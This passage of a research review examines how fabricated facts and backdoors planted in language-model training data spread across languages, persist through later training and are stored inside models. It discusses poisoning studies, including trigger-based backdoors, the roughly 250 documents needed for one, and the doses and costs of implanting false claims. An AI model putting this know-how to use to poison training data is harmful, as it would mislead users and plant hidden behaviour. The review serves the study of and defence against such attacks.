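Research on backdoors has also produced conflicting results about transfer. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour, planted in training, that appears only when a certain trigger is present. In *TUBA*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) altered instruction-tuning data in one or two languages and report success rates above 90% in more than seven of twelve languages. In the model they studied most closely, they had to alter data in two languages to reach those figures. When they altered only one, the backdoor crossed readily to a few languages and hardly at all to many others.

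In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a survey that includes new tests, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that cross-lingual transfer failed entirely in models of 1 to 4 billion parameters. Model size may explain the disagreement, since He and colleagues found that more capable models were more susceptible, but other differences in the models and training could also be responsible. A backdoor can be a fixed reaction that requires no recall of names or details, so neither result is strong evidence of how far a fabricated story would spread.

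### Why did 20 articles work when thousands of mentions hardly did?

Lu and Koehn's models repeated many fabricated stories in other languages after training on just 20 articles about each. In the Persian experiment, accuracy was only about 50% on multiple-choice questions about facts whose subjects had hundreds of thousands of English mentions. No study has compared the two set-ups directly, so what follows is analysis, not an experimental result.

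The 20 articles and the thousands of mentions are different kinds of count, because each article contained the fabricated claim, whereas most sentences that mention a famous scientist or city do not state the fact being tested. The articles were also concentrated in a small collection, and the Armenian model, for example, had nearly memorised its share of them. The English mentions were scattered through 187 billion tokens. On rare subjects, the small model in the Persian experiment had not even learned the facts in English, so the thousands of mentions mostly show how hard it is for such a model to learn a fact at all.

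The gap shrinks if we count only facts the model had learned. The corrected estimate for English facts asked about in Persian was between a fifth and a quarter. Lu and Koehn's counts were typically above 20 out of 100 when either language was low-resource. Their low-resource languages include Urdu, whose script is closely related to Persian's. The tests were so different that this agreement may be a coincidence, but it suggests that the Persian result is less of an outlier than it first appears. Lu and Koehn's counts above 40 between high-resource languages are harder to reconcile with the roughly 10% that Xiang and colleagues found for imaginary authors.

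The leading questions and looser scoring in the news experiment probably explain much of that difference. Model size and the order of training don't explain it well, because both experiments used models of about the same size that already had some command of the languages involved. Forced choice can't explain the low Persian scores either, because it makes the task easier by only requiring the model to recognise the right answer. The scores would probably have been even lower with free answers.

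Model size seems to explain less about whether a fact transfers between languages than about whether a model learns it. Bajpai and colleagues found that even models of 1 to 4 billion parameters were 50% to 80% as accurate in other languages as in the source language. In tests by Lasik and colleagues, the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 scored higher than the 8-billion version in Polish (37% to 28%) and Japanese (23% to 15%). These comparisons don't include models as small as the one in the Persian experiment, so its size may still have limited transfer somewhat.

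Script probably contributed too, since English and Persian share no letters. But it cannot be decisive for every kind of claim, because stories often crossed among Lu and Koehn's high-resource languages, which included Russian and Chinese. A different script probably hinders transfer more when the answer is a name than when it is the gist of a story.

Perhaps the most interesting difference is the order of training. Llama 3 was already multilingual when it was trained on the fabricated stories, so it could in principle connect a new claim with words it had already learned in each language. The model in the Persian experiment learned its facts before it learned any Persian, and then had to connect them with Persian without training on any Persian sentences that named their subjects.

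Lasik and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that order matters. Giving Llama 3 8B extra Polish text before it learned the invented facts raised its score in Polish from 28% to 42%, and extra Japanese text raised its score in Japanese from 15% to 19%. Extra Chinese text made almost no difference. For a 3-billion-parameter version, prior training that included translations raised scores in Polish and Chinese by more than 70%. However, the original models already had some ability in these languages, so the results show the value of better language skills more than the effect of order.

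If order does matter, a false fact should spread across languages more easily when a model learns it after becoming multilingual than when the model learns the fact first and a new language later. Ordinary multilingual pretraining lies between these cases, because the model learns the languages and the facts together. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) studies that case by adding 2,048 invented facts to pretraining in controlled languages and amounts, and its title suggests that transfer is poor.

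Experiments with artificial languages in *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025) suggest that facts transfer better when the languages are harder to tell apart or when facts appear about equally often in each. A false fact that appears only in Urdu or Armenian, which are written in very different scripts from English, would meet neither condition for transfer to English.

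## Where in the model is a false fact stored, and do languages share it?

How easily a false fact moves between languages should depend partly on how the model stores it. There are three simple pictures of this.

The first possibility is that all languages share one store, so the model retrieves the same fact whatever language a question is in. A falsehood planted in one language should then appear in the model's answers about as often in every other language it handles well, and the true answer should disappear from all of them at once.

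If a model stores facts separately for each language, one that learned from English text that the capital of France is Marseille would still answer "Paris" in Russian. A false fact would reach only the languages in which someone had published it.

The third picture combines a shared store with language-specific steps. The model converts a question into a common internal form, finds the answer there, and converts it into the language it is writing. A Russian question could then retrieve a planted falsehood that the model fails to express in Russian. We would expect vague answers, wrong names and replies in the wrong language, and telling the model to reply in the source language should help it state the falsehood.

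Results with invented facts are evidence against both a fully shared store and entirely separate stores for each language. Xiang and colleagues' models recalled such facts far better in the training language than in any other, which is too uneven for a fully shared store. But the copy trained in English answered many more German questions correctly when it replied in English, which could not happen if German questions reached only a German store. Questions and answers alone can't show where a fact is stored, so some researchers have examined the model's internal computation.

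### Layers and hidden states

A language model represents each token of text as a list of numbers, which it updates through a stack of layers. Some parts of a layer, called attention heads, copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, while other parts transform the list at each position separately. The list at a given layer and position is called a hidden state. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's hidden state by a matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score, or logit. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities.

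Anything the model has learned must be stored in its parameters, which persist between prompts, because hidden states exist only while the model is processing a prompt. The methods described below read or alter hidden states, so they give only indirect evidence about where a false fact is stored.

### Replacing 52 well-known facts

In *Layer of Truth* (October 2025, revised February 2026), Churina and colleagues tried to trace planted falsehoods through a model's layers. They chose 52 well-established facts, had GPT-5 propose a plausible wrong answer to each, and checked the results by hand. The atomic number of gold became 78 instead of 79, and the rubber object hockey players hit became a ball instead of a puck. The training texts stated the true or false version in many styles, including forum posts, news items and encyclopedia entries.

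Four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, then underwent continued pretraining on these texts alone. Each run took about 12,000 steps with four texts per step, or roughly 900 texts per fact. The poison ratio, meaning the share of statements about these 52 facts that were false, was 10%, 50%, 90% or 100%.

The table shows how often the models gave the planted answer and the average preference at the last layer of the 3-billion-parameter model. Negative values indicate a preference for the false answer.

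| Poison ratio | Planted answers, all model sizes | Mean preference at the last layer, 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% | +3 to +4 |
| 50% | 27–33% | −1.5 |
| 90% | above 55% | −4.5 |
| 100% | above 55% | −7.3 |

The highest rate was about 64%, in the 7-billion-parameter model. Churina and colleagues write in their abstract that poison ratios of 50–100% flipped over 55% of responses, but their results support this only for ratios of 90% and 100%.

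Typically 25% to 35% of answers matched neither the true nor the planted version, and this share changed little with the poison ratio, so more false text mostly replaced correct answers with planted ones. Some of the failures were unrelated to the false text. Before any of this training, one model answered "hockey stick" when the choices were puck, ball, disc and shuttlecock.

The training also did some general damage. On HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage, the 3-billion-parameter model's score fell from 0.53 to between 0.37 and 0.41. At this size, training on thousands of variations of the same 52 facts is a likelier cause than their falsity. Churina and colleagues report that a control model trained only on true statements declined by 0.15 to 0.17 by the later checkpoints, while the average declines in the poisoned models of the same size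 were 0.12 to 0.16. They nevertheless blame the false text, on the grounds that the control declined much less.

### How sudden were the flips?

Churina and colleagues tested checkpoints, copies of the models saved at intervals during training. They report that the models' preferences often stayed stable over several checkpoints and then shifted quickly to the false answer. When all the text was false, a visible shift came after about 1,000 steps, or roughly 77 false texts per fact. They suggest that false associations build up unnoticed until they pass a threshold and become dominant.

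Part of the suddenness may come from the scoring method. An answer counts as poisoned as soon as the preference drops below zero, so a smooth decline can look like a jump.

Their averages for the 3-billion-parameter model can also be explained without a threshold. At a ratio of 100%, the mean preference at the last layer fell from +0.5 at step 100 to −4.8 at step 1,161 and −7.3 at the end. About two-thirds of the fall came in the first tenth of training, when the parameter updates were largest. At a ratio of 50%, the mean was only −0.6 halfway through and −1.5 at the end, which looks more like a gradual drift.

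### Reading an answer before the last layer

The logit lens shows which of two answers has the higher logit partway through the model's computation. For example, theaquestion "What animal runs the fastest?" had the planted answer "tiger" in place of the correct answer, "cheetah". Researchers take the final token's hidden state after, say, layer 20, skip the remaining layers and multiply the state by the output matrix. This gives the logits the model would have produced if it had stopped there. They then subtract the logit of "tiger" from that of "cheetah", and repeat this at every layer.

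For one-token answers, this difference at the last layer equals the log-likelihood preference, so a difference of −7.3 means odds of about 1,500 to 1 for the false answer.

At ratios of 50% and above, the damage was concentrated in the last 12 layers (25 to 36) of the 3-billion-parameter model. On the cheetah question, the true answer still led by 2 to 3 points at layer 24 of the poisoned model. The false answer overtook it around layer 28 and finished 11.5 points ahead. In a checkpoint from early in training, the true answer finished about 4.5 points ahead. The pattern varied by question, and on one about the zebra, where the planted answer was "okapi", the false answer pulled ahead as early as layer 9.

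In an appendix, Churina and colleagues suggest that the training mainly disrupted the last steps of producing an answer and left much of the stored knowledge in place. In the abstract, however, they write that misinformation can "overwrite specific factual knowledge". The logit lens can't show which account is right.

One reason is that the lens's readings in early layers can be meaningless. On the cheetah question, the lens gave "cheetah" a lead of about 18 points at layer 0, before any computation. The final token's hidden state at that layer encodes only the token itself, which might be a question mark, so the lead can't reflect knowledge about cheetahs. Churina and colleagues nevertheless treat it as a sign that the correct knowledge was intact at that point.

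The middle layers are also hard to interpret. Averaged over the 52 questions, they showed almost no preference between the true and false answers, even at the early checkpoint, so the lens does not show true answers surviving there. Perhaps any answer becomes readable only near the end of the network, in which case the damage would appear in the late layers wherever the false fact was stored.

Churina and colleagues also found evidence of damage outside the late layers. They compared the hidden states of clean and poisoned models and found them broadly similar, with the largest differences in the first and last layers. The change in the first layers was especially large when all the training text was false.

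### Replacing a hidden state, switching off a head

Activation patching goes further than the logit lens because it changes the model's computation. Researchers run a clean copy of the model on a question and save the final token's hidden state after a chosen layer. They then run the poisoned copy on the same question, insert the saved state at the same layer and let the remaining layers run. The patch works if the poisoned copy then gives the true answer a higher probability than the false one. Repeating this for each layer shows where a patch works best.

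Churina and colleagues patched layers in the 0.5- and 3-billion-parameter models. Patches in early layers had little effect. Patching worked best in layers 19 to 24 of the smaller model and 29 to 36 of the larger one, and it rescued up to 56.8% of the answers. Replacing three neighbouring layers at once was not consistently better than replacing one.

They also conclude that strongly preferred false answers were harder to reverse, but their reported correlations (−0.58 in the smaller model and −0.74 in the larger) seem to indicate the opposite. These compare each question's starting preference, where a lower number means a stronger preference for the false answer, with the improvement from patching. Because the correlations are negative, questions with a stronger preference for the false answer tended to improve more. Patching may still have reversed those answers less often, since they needed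 a larger improvement before the true answer was ahead.

Head ablation removes a head's output, whereas patching replaces it. Churina and colleagues set the output of one attention head at a time to zero at the final token and measured how far the model's preference for the true answer moved. If the preference fell, the head had been supporting the true answer. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the few heads with large effects were mostly in late layers. In the 0.5-billion-parameter model, some were much earlier, including at least one in layer 1, so this pattern may not hold at every size.

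### Can patching show where a fact is stored?

Because all these interventions were at the final token, Churina and colleagues rightly describe the results as evidence about how a model expresses an answer rather than proof that these layers are necessary throughout the computation.

A patch brings in everything the clean model has computed for the final token up to that layer. Late in the network, this includes a nearly finished answer, and few poisoned layers remain to change it. Later patches should therefore tend to work better regardless of where the false fact is stored. It is surprising that the rescue rate was no higher than 56.8%. Perhaps the clean model itself didn't prefer the true answer on every question.

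Patches at the final token can also miss storage in earlier layers. Suppose the model looks up the capital of France while processing the word "France" and copies the result to the final token many layers later. An early patch at the final token would then have no effect, even if the parameters holding the fact were in that layer. A later patch could change the answer, but this wouldn't show where the fact is stored.

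A more direct test would be to restore only the late layers of a poisoned model to their original values and ask for the capital of France again. If the model still answered "Marseille", the earlier layers would have to hold at least part of the falsehood. Churina and colleagues do not report such a test.

Some of the models' answers suggest that the truth had not disappeared. At the first checkpoint where the model answered the hockey question with "ball", it also completed a sentence about what the object is called by describing a small, hard disc of vulcanised rubber, which is a puck. Training had changed the answer to some questions without erasing the description. This is a single example, but it fits the appendix better than the abstract.

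Churina and colleagues also prompted poisoned models to explain their false answers. They reasoned that if the training had changed only superficial word associations, the outputs would contradict the false answer or justify it incoherently. One explanation from a 7-billion-parameter model was that the atomic number of helium is 4 because helium has four protons, when it has two. After more training, many explanations broke down into repetition or chatty fragments that resembled the forum posts. These results are weak evidence about storage because the prompt contained the false answer, and a model may well generate a justification for a false statement on request even if it was never trained on it. The published examples include no explanations from clean models for comparison.

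### The same facts in Russian

The planted text was in English. To test for transfer, Churina and colleagues had a native speaker translate the questions, along with the correct and planted answers, into Russian. As training went on, correct answers became rarer in both languages. More of the English answers matched the planted version, while more of the Russian ones matched neither version. Churina and colleagues don't give percentages for this pattern.

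The result fits the third picture fairly well. False English text could have weakened the true answer in a shared store, so the model lost it in Russian too, while often failing at the step that puts the planted answer into Russian. If the stores were fully separate, the English text would not have changed the Russian answers.

Another possible explanation is that thousands of training steps on narrow English text damaged the models' Russian in general. If so, the models would also have done worse in Russian on facts that no one had tampered with, but the paper doesn't report Russian scores for such facts.

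The scoring may also have overcounted replies that matched neither answer. Names in Russian change their endings depending on their role in the sentence, so if the scoring accepted only one form of "Marseille", it would have missed the name in some Russian sentences and in any reply written in English.

### Where true facts fail to cross

Research on true facts gives more detailed evidence about the steps between languages. In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) asked two models about 2,619 facts. (They are a different team from the Wang and colleagues who taught models invented facts about 2048.) The models were Llama 2 7B, trained mostly on English, and BLOOM-560M, whose training text was 31% English. The team used the logit lens to track the rank of the right answer among all tokens, both in English and in the language of the question.

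In Llama 2, the English version of the answer and the version in the question's language both began to rise in the ranking at around layer 12. After layer 28, the English version fell while the other kept rising.

Hidden states for the same question in different languages were most alike in the middle layers. To find out why, the researchers also compared hidden states for questions that did not match. These began to diverge at around layer 9 when the questions were about different kinds of fact, such as a capital and an official language, but stayed close until about layer 12 when the questions were about the capitals of two different countries. The model therefore seems to identify the kind of fact first, then the particular answer, and then put that answer into the right language.

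When the models answered a question correctly in English but wrongly in another language, the right answer still rose in the middle layers on average, but a wrong one overtook it near the end. For example, when asked in Chinese for the capital of Canada, Llama 2 had "Ottawa" in English in its middle layers and then answered "Toronto" in Chinese.

As a possible fix, Wang, Adel and colleagues replaced the last few layers with a simple linear formula, fitted to questions the models had answered correctly. Accuracy rose from 71.5% to 76.1% in Llama 2 and from 43.2% to 51.7% in BLOOM. This is stronger evidence than the logit lens alone, because bypassing the last layers corrected some answers. But errors fell by only about a sixth. The rest may have needed a better formula, or the models may have failed in earlier layers or never learned the fact.

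*Paths Not Taken* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar process, in which models recall the answer through a mechanism centred on English and then translate it into the language of the question. But the shared form need not be English. Wang, Adel and colleagues identified the languages of the highest-ranked tokens in BLOOM's middle layers and found a mixture that included French, Spanish and German.

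If a planted falsehood were stored in the same way, questions in many languages could retrieve it, and many of the failures would occur at the end, when the model selects its output words. However, a fact like the capital of Canada probably appears in the training text of every major language, and its shared form may have developed for that reason. A fabrication published in a single language is not repeated across languages in this way.

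Hausa is the clearest case. Lu and Koehn's Hausa stories mostly stayed in Hausa, which looks much more like a separate store.

### Replies in the source language

Another clue is which languages the news models replied in. Lu and Koehn examined replies to questions that were in neither English nor the source language of the false articles. When questions in high-resource languages were about real stories, 89% of the replies contained English, 49% the language of the question and 3% the source language. These figures add up to more than 100% because a reply could mix languages.

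When questions in high-resource languages were about the false stories, English appeared in 62% of the replies, the language of the question in 46%, and the source language in 30%. For example, a model trained on Armenian fabrications might answer a French question in Armenian.

When asked about the false stories in low-resource languages, models often gave replies that included text in the source language. Lu and Koehn conclude that models answer questions in high-resource languages using knowledge that has transferred between languages, but answer those in low-resource languages using knowledge still tied to the original text.

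That contrast is probably overstated. For high-resource questions, the source language accounted for 3% of replies about the real stories and 30% of replies about the false ones, which suggests that the fabrications were partly tied to their source language for these questions too.

The low-resource replies are also weaker evidence than they seem. When low-resource questions were about the real stories, 19% of the replies still contained the source language, although every real article was in English. Training on 2,000 articles in Hausa, for instance, may have made a model more likely to write in Hausa on any topic. The same tendency probably explains why some of the replies about the false stories contained the source language.

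### One store or several?

For languages a model handles well, the results best fit a shared store with language-specific steps. The Hausa results suggest that some fabrications remain largely confined to the language they were learned in. Where a false fact is stored, and whether languages share it, may therefore depend on the language and on how the model learned the fact. A single model could store facts in both ways.

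Attempts to remove or change knowledge also suggest that languages only partly share it. In *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026), removing a stereotype in English did not always remove it in Hindi. *Editing Across Languages* (Durrani, Mousi and Dalvi, 2025) reviews efforts to make knowledge edits carry over reliably between languages. But a failed removal doesn't prove that the model stores the fact separately for each language, because training in English may stop the model from retrieving a shared fact when asked in English but not when asked in Hindi.

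Patching between languages would test this more directly. Researchers could plant a story in Hausa, ask about it in Hausa and save the hidden state from a middle layer, then insert that state while the same model was processing the question in English. If the model then produced the story in English, its later layers could express it in English, and the original failure must have come earlier, when the English question did not retrieve the story. If it still failed, the problem would more likely be in the later steps, or the story would be stored in a form the model cannot use in English. None of these studies tried this with a planted fact.

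An invented event may also be stored differently from a falsehood that replaces a well-known fact. The models in *Layer of Truth* had already learned the answer "Paris", so the false text had to compete with that answer, and a clean copy of the model could restore it. The hidden messages in the museum's artworks were invented, so a clean model has no earlier answer about them to restore.

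## How much repetition does a fabrication need, and how long does it last?

A fabricated story may appear early in pretraining, with trillions of tokens still to come. Whether the finished model repeats it depends on how much each copy raised the story's probability and how much of that increase remained after the rest of training.

### Gains and losses during pretraining

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024), Chang, Park and colleagues measured how repetition affects a model's learning of invented facts and how long that learning lasts. They continued pretraining saved intermediate versions of OLMo, a model with openly published training data, and inserted passages about invented subjects, such as the Zorgon-Calidus government of Mars, into the normal text. Some passages appeared once, while others appeared ten times, 100 training steps apart,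 either word for word or reworded each time. The researchers then tracked the probability the model assigned to key phrases from the passages.

The probability the model assigned to test sentences jumped after each exposure and then declined. The jump was largest for sentences the model had seen, smaller for paraphrases, and smallest for sentences that combined several statements from a passage. A model with 7 billion parameters gained more from each exposure than one with 1 billion. However, a version pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more per exposure than one pretrained on 170 billion.

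The decline was fast at first and then slow. It roughly followed the formula

change in the share of the gain retained ≈ −a × log(t₂/t₁)

where t₁ and t₂ are two points in time, counted in steps since the peak, and a is the rate of forgetting. The model therefore loses as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. Identical copies produced larger gains than reworded ones, but the gains also faded faster (a was 0.25 for identical copies and 0.21 for reworded ones in the version trained on 500 billion tokens). After 2,000 steps, the two kinds of copy had left the model at a similar level.

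Chang and colleagues infer from this that a model's gains on a fact build up only if the fact recurs before the previous gain has vanished. If a gain takes 10,000 steps to disappear, a claim that appears every 5,000 steps will build up, but one that appears every 20,000 steps will start from nothing each time, however long training lasts. They offer this as a hypothesis to explain why models know so little about obscure subjects. They estimated when a gain vanishes by extending the fitted line.

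If they are right, a burst of copies should work better than the same number spread across training, and a fabrication near the end of training should work better than an earlier one. Experiments that use continued pretraining would then overstate how well a falsehood scattered through the training data lasts.

### Absurd claims last longer than ordinary ones

The kind of claim matters too. For *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (2024), Sun, Miller and colleagues wrote five absurd claims and 200 wordings of each, a dataset they named "Outlandish". One claim is that mammals came to Earth from Uranus 79 million years ago, riding the space toilet that killed the dinosaurs. They fed the claims one at a time to PaLM, an 8-billion-parameter Google model, while it was training on ordinary instructions and answers. Then they stopped showing the claim, continued the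 training, and checked whether the model could still predict the unusual words ("Uranus", "79", "toilet") from the text before them.

The model could often still predict the repeated text 10,000 steps after the last copy. With only ten copies, it forgot quickly at first, but the forgetting then levelled off and it retained some of the words. One copy every 1,200 steps was enough for the model to predict the text perfectly.

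For comparison, the researchers wrote mundane texts that used the same unusual words sensibly, and jumbled versions of the absurd texts with the words in random order. The model forgot both much sooner than the absurd texts. The researchers compare this to human memory, which also tends to discard dull or incomprehensible material. They also found that the parameter changes caused by an absurd claim were almost unrelated to those caused by the main training. This could explain why later training weakened the claim so little, but not why the mundane texts faded faster.

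The abstract gives the duration as "tens of thousands of training steps", but the runs lasted 10,000 to 15,000 steps. The steps were also very small. Most experiments used two texts per step, so 10,000 steps covered about 20,000 texts, as many as OLMo processes in ten steps of pretraining. The result shows that absurd claims can survive many small updates, but not that they would survive months of pretraining.

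The test also measures recall of wording. A model that completes the sentence about Uranus correctly might still give the standard account when asked where mammals come from.

### Leaks into unrelated answers

In the same experiments, the model began giving "79" for other quantities, such as how fast mammals run. A follow-up, *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (Sun, Aksitov and colleagues, 2025), studied this effect, called priming, with a much larger version of the dataset, containing 1,320 texts that range from true statements to random words. Each text is built around one of 12 keywords. One text states that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion. After training on it, a model wrote that polluted water is often a muddy brown "but it can also be vermilion", and it also used the word for sand and human skin.

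Sun and colleagues measured priming as the keyword's probability after training divided by its probability before, averaged over unrelated sentences on the same theme. The best predictor of priming was how improbable the keyword was in the training text before the model trained on it. Priming usually occurred when that probability was below about 1 in 1,000, and there was little above that threshold. The pattern appeared after as few as three copies of a text, spaced 20 steps apart, and it held in PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models. Training on a colour keyword raised its probability far less in prompts on other themes, such as countries or jobs.

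To test whether surprise caused the priming, researchers rewrote the 48 texts with the strongest effects so that each led up to its keyword more gradually. The median priming score fell by 75% in PaLM 2 and by about 50% in Gemma and Llama, while the models still learned the original text.

A planted story could therefore affect answers to questions on other topics. If it gives a little-known company an improbable role in a scandal, the company's name might appear in answers about other scandals. This extrapolates from findings on single words in English, and no one has tested whether the effect carries over to other languages.

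### A share of the data or a number of documents?

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that, for one kind of attack, the share of the training data that is poisoned hardly matters. Researchers used to express the amount of false text as such a share. If an attack needed a fixed share, larger corpora would be harder to attack because the attacker would have to plant more documents.

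Researchers pretrained 72 models, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on up to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data, each consisting of some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish, to create a backdoor that would make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, although those 250 made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest model and only 0.00016% for the largest.

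The number of poisoned documents also mattered more than their share of the training data when the team continued pretraining a 6.9-billion-parameter model, this time with a trigger that switched its output from English to German. The same was true when they fine-tuned chat models to obey harmful requests containing a trigger.

This seems to conflict with the idea that widely spaced exposures fade before they can add up. The largest model's training data contained on average only one poisoned document per billion tokens. The poisoning may still have worked partly because larger models gain more from each exposure, which would offset the wider spacing. The trigger also appears nowhere else in the data, so ordinary text may do little to weaken what the model has learned about it, although the language-switching backdoor did slowly weaken when training continued on clean text.

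That second point is the main reason not to apply the figure of 250 to false facts. Many honest documents contradict the claim that Marseille is the capital of France, while none contradict a secret trigger phrase. If a corpus has 1,000 documents that name Paris as the capital and someone adds 250 that name Marseille, one in five of these documents is false. In a corpus a hundred times larger, with 100,000 documents naming Paris, the same 250 would be about one in 400.

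*Layer of Truth* provides some evidence that this competition matters. When all the text was false, the models' preferences visibly shifted after about 77 false texts per fact. When only 10% was false, the models saw about 90 false texts per fact over the whole run but rarely gave the planted answer. For an invented event that no other document mentions, a fixed number of false texts may be a better guide, because nothing competes with them.

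A backdoor is also easier to learn than a false fact, because the model only has to react to a fixed phrase, and the test contains that exact phrase. To repeat a false fact, the model has to recognise a question in new words and produce a particular answer. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more documents.

The best estimate of how many documents a false fact needs comes from Slocum and colleagues, who trained Llama 3.3 70B on 500, 2,000, 10,000 or 40,000 invented documents about a single claim. The model's answers typically began to favor the claim between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or roughly 1 to 5 million tokens. Blatantly false claims needed more. For the more plausible claims, training repeatedly on a smaller set of documents worked about as well as using more distinct ones.

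Lu and Koehn needed only 20 articles per story, but their test was easier, and many of the claims in the larger experiment contradicted something the model had already learned. Writing 40,000 documents cost only about $80 with one commercial model and $16 with another, so a propagandist would find it harder to get the documents into the training data than to produce them.

None of these experiments measured how much repetition a claim needs before a model will state it in another language. It probably needs more than in the source language, since recall is usually weaker in other languages.

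### Do planted claims survive instruction tuning?

Models usually undergo further training after pretraining before people use them. This later training could in principle remove a planted claim, either by correcting it or by teaching the model to answer more carefully.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* by pretraining models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned. In one set of models, the poisoned text promoted 50 false factual comparisons, such as that California is larger than Texas, and 50 product preferences, such as HP printers over Epson ones. The models then went through instruction tuning and further training on preferred answers.

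The bias survived both stages. On questions worded differently from those in the poisoned text, the models favoured the planted side more often than unpoisoned models did. When asked about Texas and California, the 7-billion-parameter model gave the wrong answer and supported it with false figures for both areas. The bias needed no trigger, so it could affect anyone who asked.

The dose was large, though. If the researchers divided the poisoned text evenly, each comparison had about a million tokens, close to the lower end of what Slocum and colleagues needed. The text was also written as conversations in which an assistant gave the false answer, which is closer to how people later question a chatbot than most propaganda is. The paper is better known for its result with a much smaller dose, 0.001% of the data, but that result is only for a backdoor that produces gibberish. Zhang and colleagues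 did not test the false comparisons at that dose.

Survival also depended on what they planted. A backdoor meant to make models comply with harmful requests did not measurably survive the same later training, perhaps because that training deals directly with harmful requests. By the same reasoning, an obscure false claim may survive instruction tuning because none of the examples mention its subject. Consistent with this, Lu and Koehn's models still repeated the false stories after instruction tuning that did not mention them.

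Such survival could do real harm in medicine. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) inserted false medical information into a popular training dataset and found that even a small amount could produce models that endanger patients. Clinicians judged whether passages were harmful without knowing which model had written them. Alber and colleagues propose checking a model's output against a database of established medical relationships. This would catch a falsehood whatever its origin, but only on subjects the database covers.

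### How firmly does a model hold a planted claim?

A planted claim is a bigger problem if the model defends it when challenged. Slocum and colleagues told their trained models that they had just learned something false and should answer from common sense, but this lowered agreement with the planted claims only slightly. In debates with a second model that pointed out contradictions, the trained models often argued back, citing details from the invented documents. Longer reasoning hardly helped either. Qwen 3 32B sometimes noted that people commonly bake cakes at 350°F but still settled on the planted 450°F.

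Models still gave up claims from the prompt in longer arguments, even after the special training tested in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*

The variety of documents had a separate effect. Rewordings of a single text were enough for the model to repeat a claim when asked directly, but it needed many different kinds of document to apply the claim in related tasks. A campaign that publishes near-copies of one article might therefore produce a model that repeats the story when asked but rarely uses it otherwise.

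The team also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell true statements from false ones using the model's hidden states. In a strict test on Llama 3.1 8B, the probes identified most of the planted claims as false. They missed every planted claim about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of five about plausible but false earlier events. Most fabricated news resembles these missed claims because it is recent, plausible and not contradicted by anything the model has learned.

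Slocum and colleagues found blatant falsehoods harder to implant and easier to dislodge. This does not contradict the finding that absurd claims last longest, because the two experiments measured different things. A model can retain the odd wording of a claim about Uranus for thousands of steps without using it to answer a question about evolution.

### From answers to decisions

In *Misinformation Without Triggers* (October 2026), Tian and Rizoiu asked whether a model that gives a false answer also acts on it. They trained eight models on 1,000 false statements for each of several countries, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". They gave control models the same training with the true capitals.

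The models then played a game in which a program showed eight city cards, including the true capital and the planted one, and asked seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France was one of four listed cities. The program then applied a fixed rule to the answers to pick a card. The table gives the results for five of the models.

| Model | Prefers planted capital when asked directly | Game picks planted capital: true training | Game picks planted capital: false training | Game picks true capital: true training | Game picks true capital: false training |
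|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% | 21.3% | 56.5% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 97.2% | 1.8% | 4.9% | 91.4% | 87.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4% | 1.1% | 2.8% | 95.8% | 88.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.6% | 3.1% | 13.4% | 88.1% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 99.6% | 0.3% | 2.7% | 99.4% | 96.1% |

Models that almost always preferred the false capital when asked directly rarely led the program to pick it. This is partly because the rule corrects any single wrong answer. But even on one question that distinguished the two capitals, the smallest model favoured the answer that fit the false capital only 42.4% of the time, compared with 27% to 29% for the controls.

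The opposite mismatch also occurred. After a smaller dose of 500 statements, the smallest model still preferred the true capital for some countries, but those countries accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the choice switched from the true capital to the planted one. A forced choice between two answers is therefore a poor guide to how a model will use a claim, though many experiments on planted facts rely on it.

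### A number fades and the story stays

Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested 183 arsonists. In fact, 183 people had faced legal action of some kind, and police had charged 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. The researchers trained Qwen3.5 models on the posts, corrected versions or neutral text, then asked the models for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires.

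Models trained on the posts produced claims of arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 for models trained on the corrected posts and 1 for models trained on neutral text. Most of the prompts did not mention arson. Only 7 of the 15 answers contained the number 183, so a search for "183" would have missed more than half of them. Others contained 133, 18 or 13.

The researchers tested whether the number or the wording in the posts was responsible by writing passages that varied each separately. Passages about "arrests for arson" led to false claims of arrests in 58.3% of answers even when the passages gave the correct number, 24. Passages that gave the number as 183 but described charges led to no such claims.

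Models trained on the posts also repeated the number less often as training went on. When asked how many people had been charged, they answered 183 in 22 of 48 replies at an early checkpoint and in 3 of 48 at the end. But their replies did not become more accurate. On whether the number was above 50 or above 100, they were wrong in 78 of 96 cases early on and 86 of 96 at the end. The posts explain only some of these errors, since models trained on neutral text were wrong in 68 of 96 cases. The whole case study rests on one family of claims and three training runs per condition, and the runs varied a good deal.

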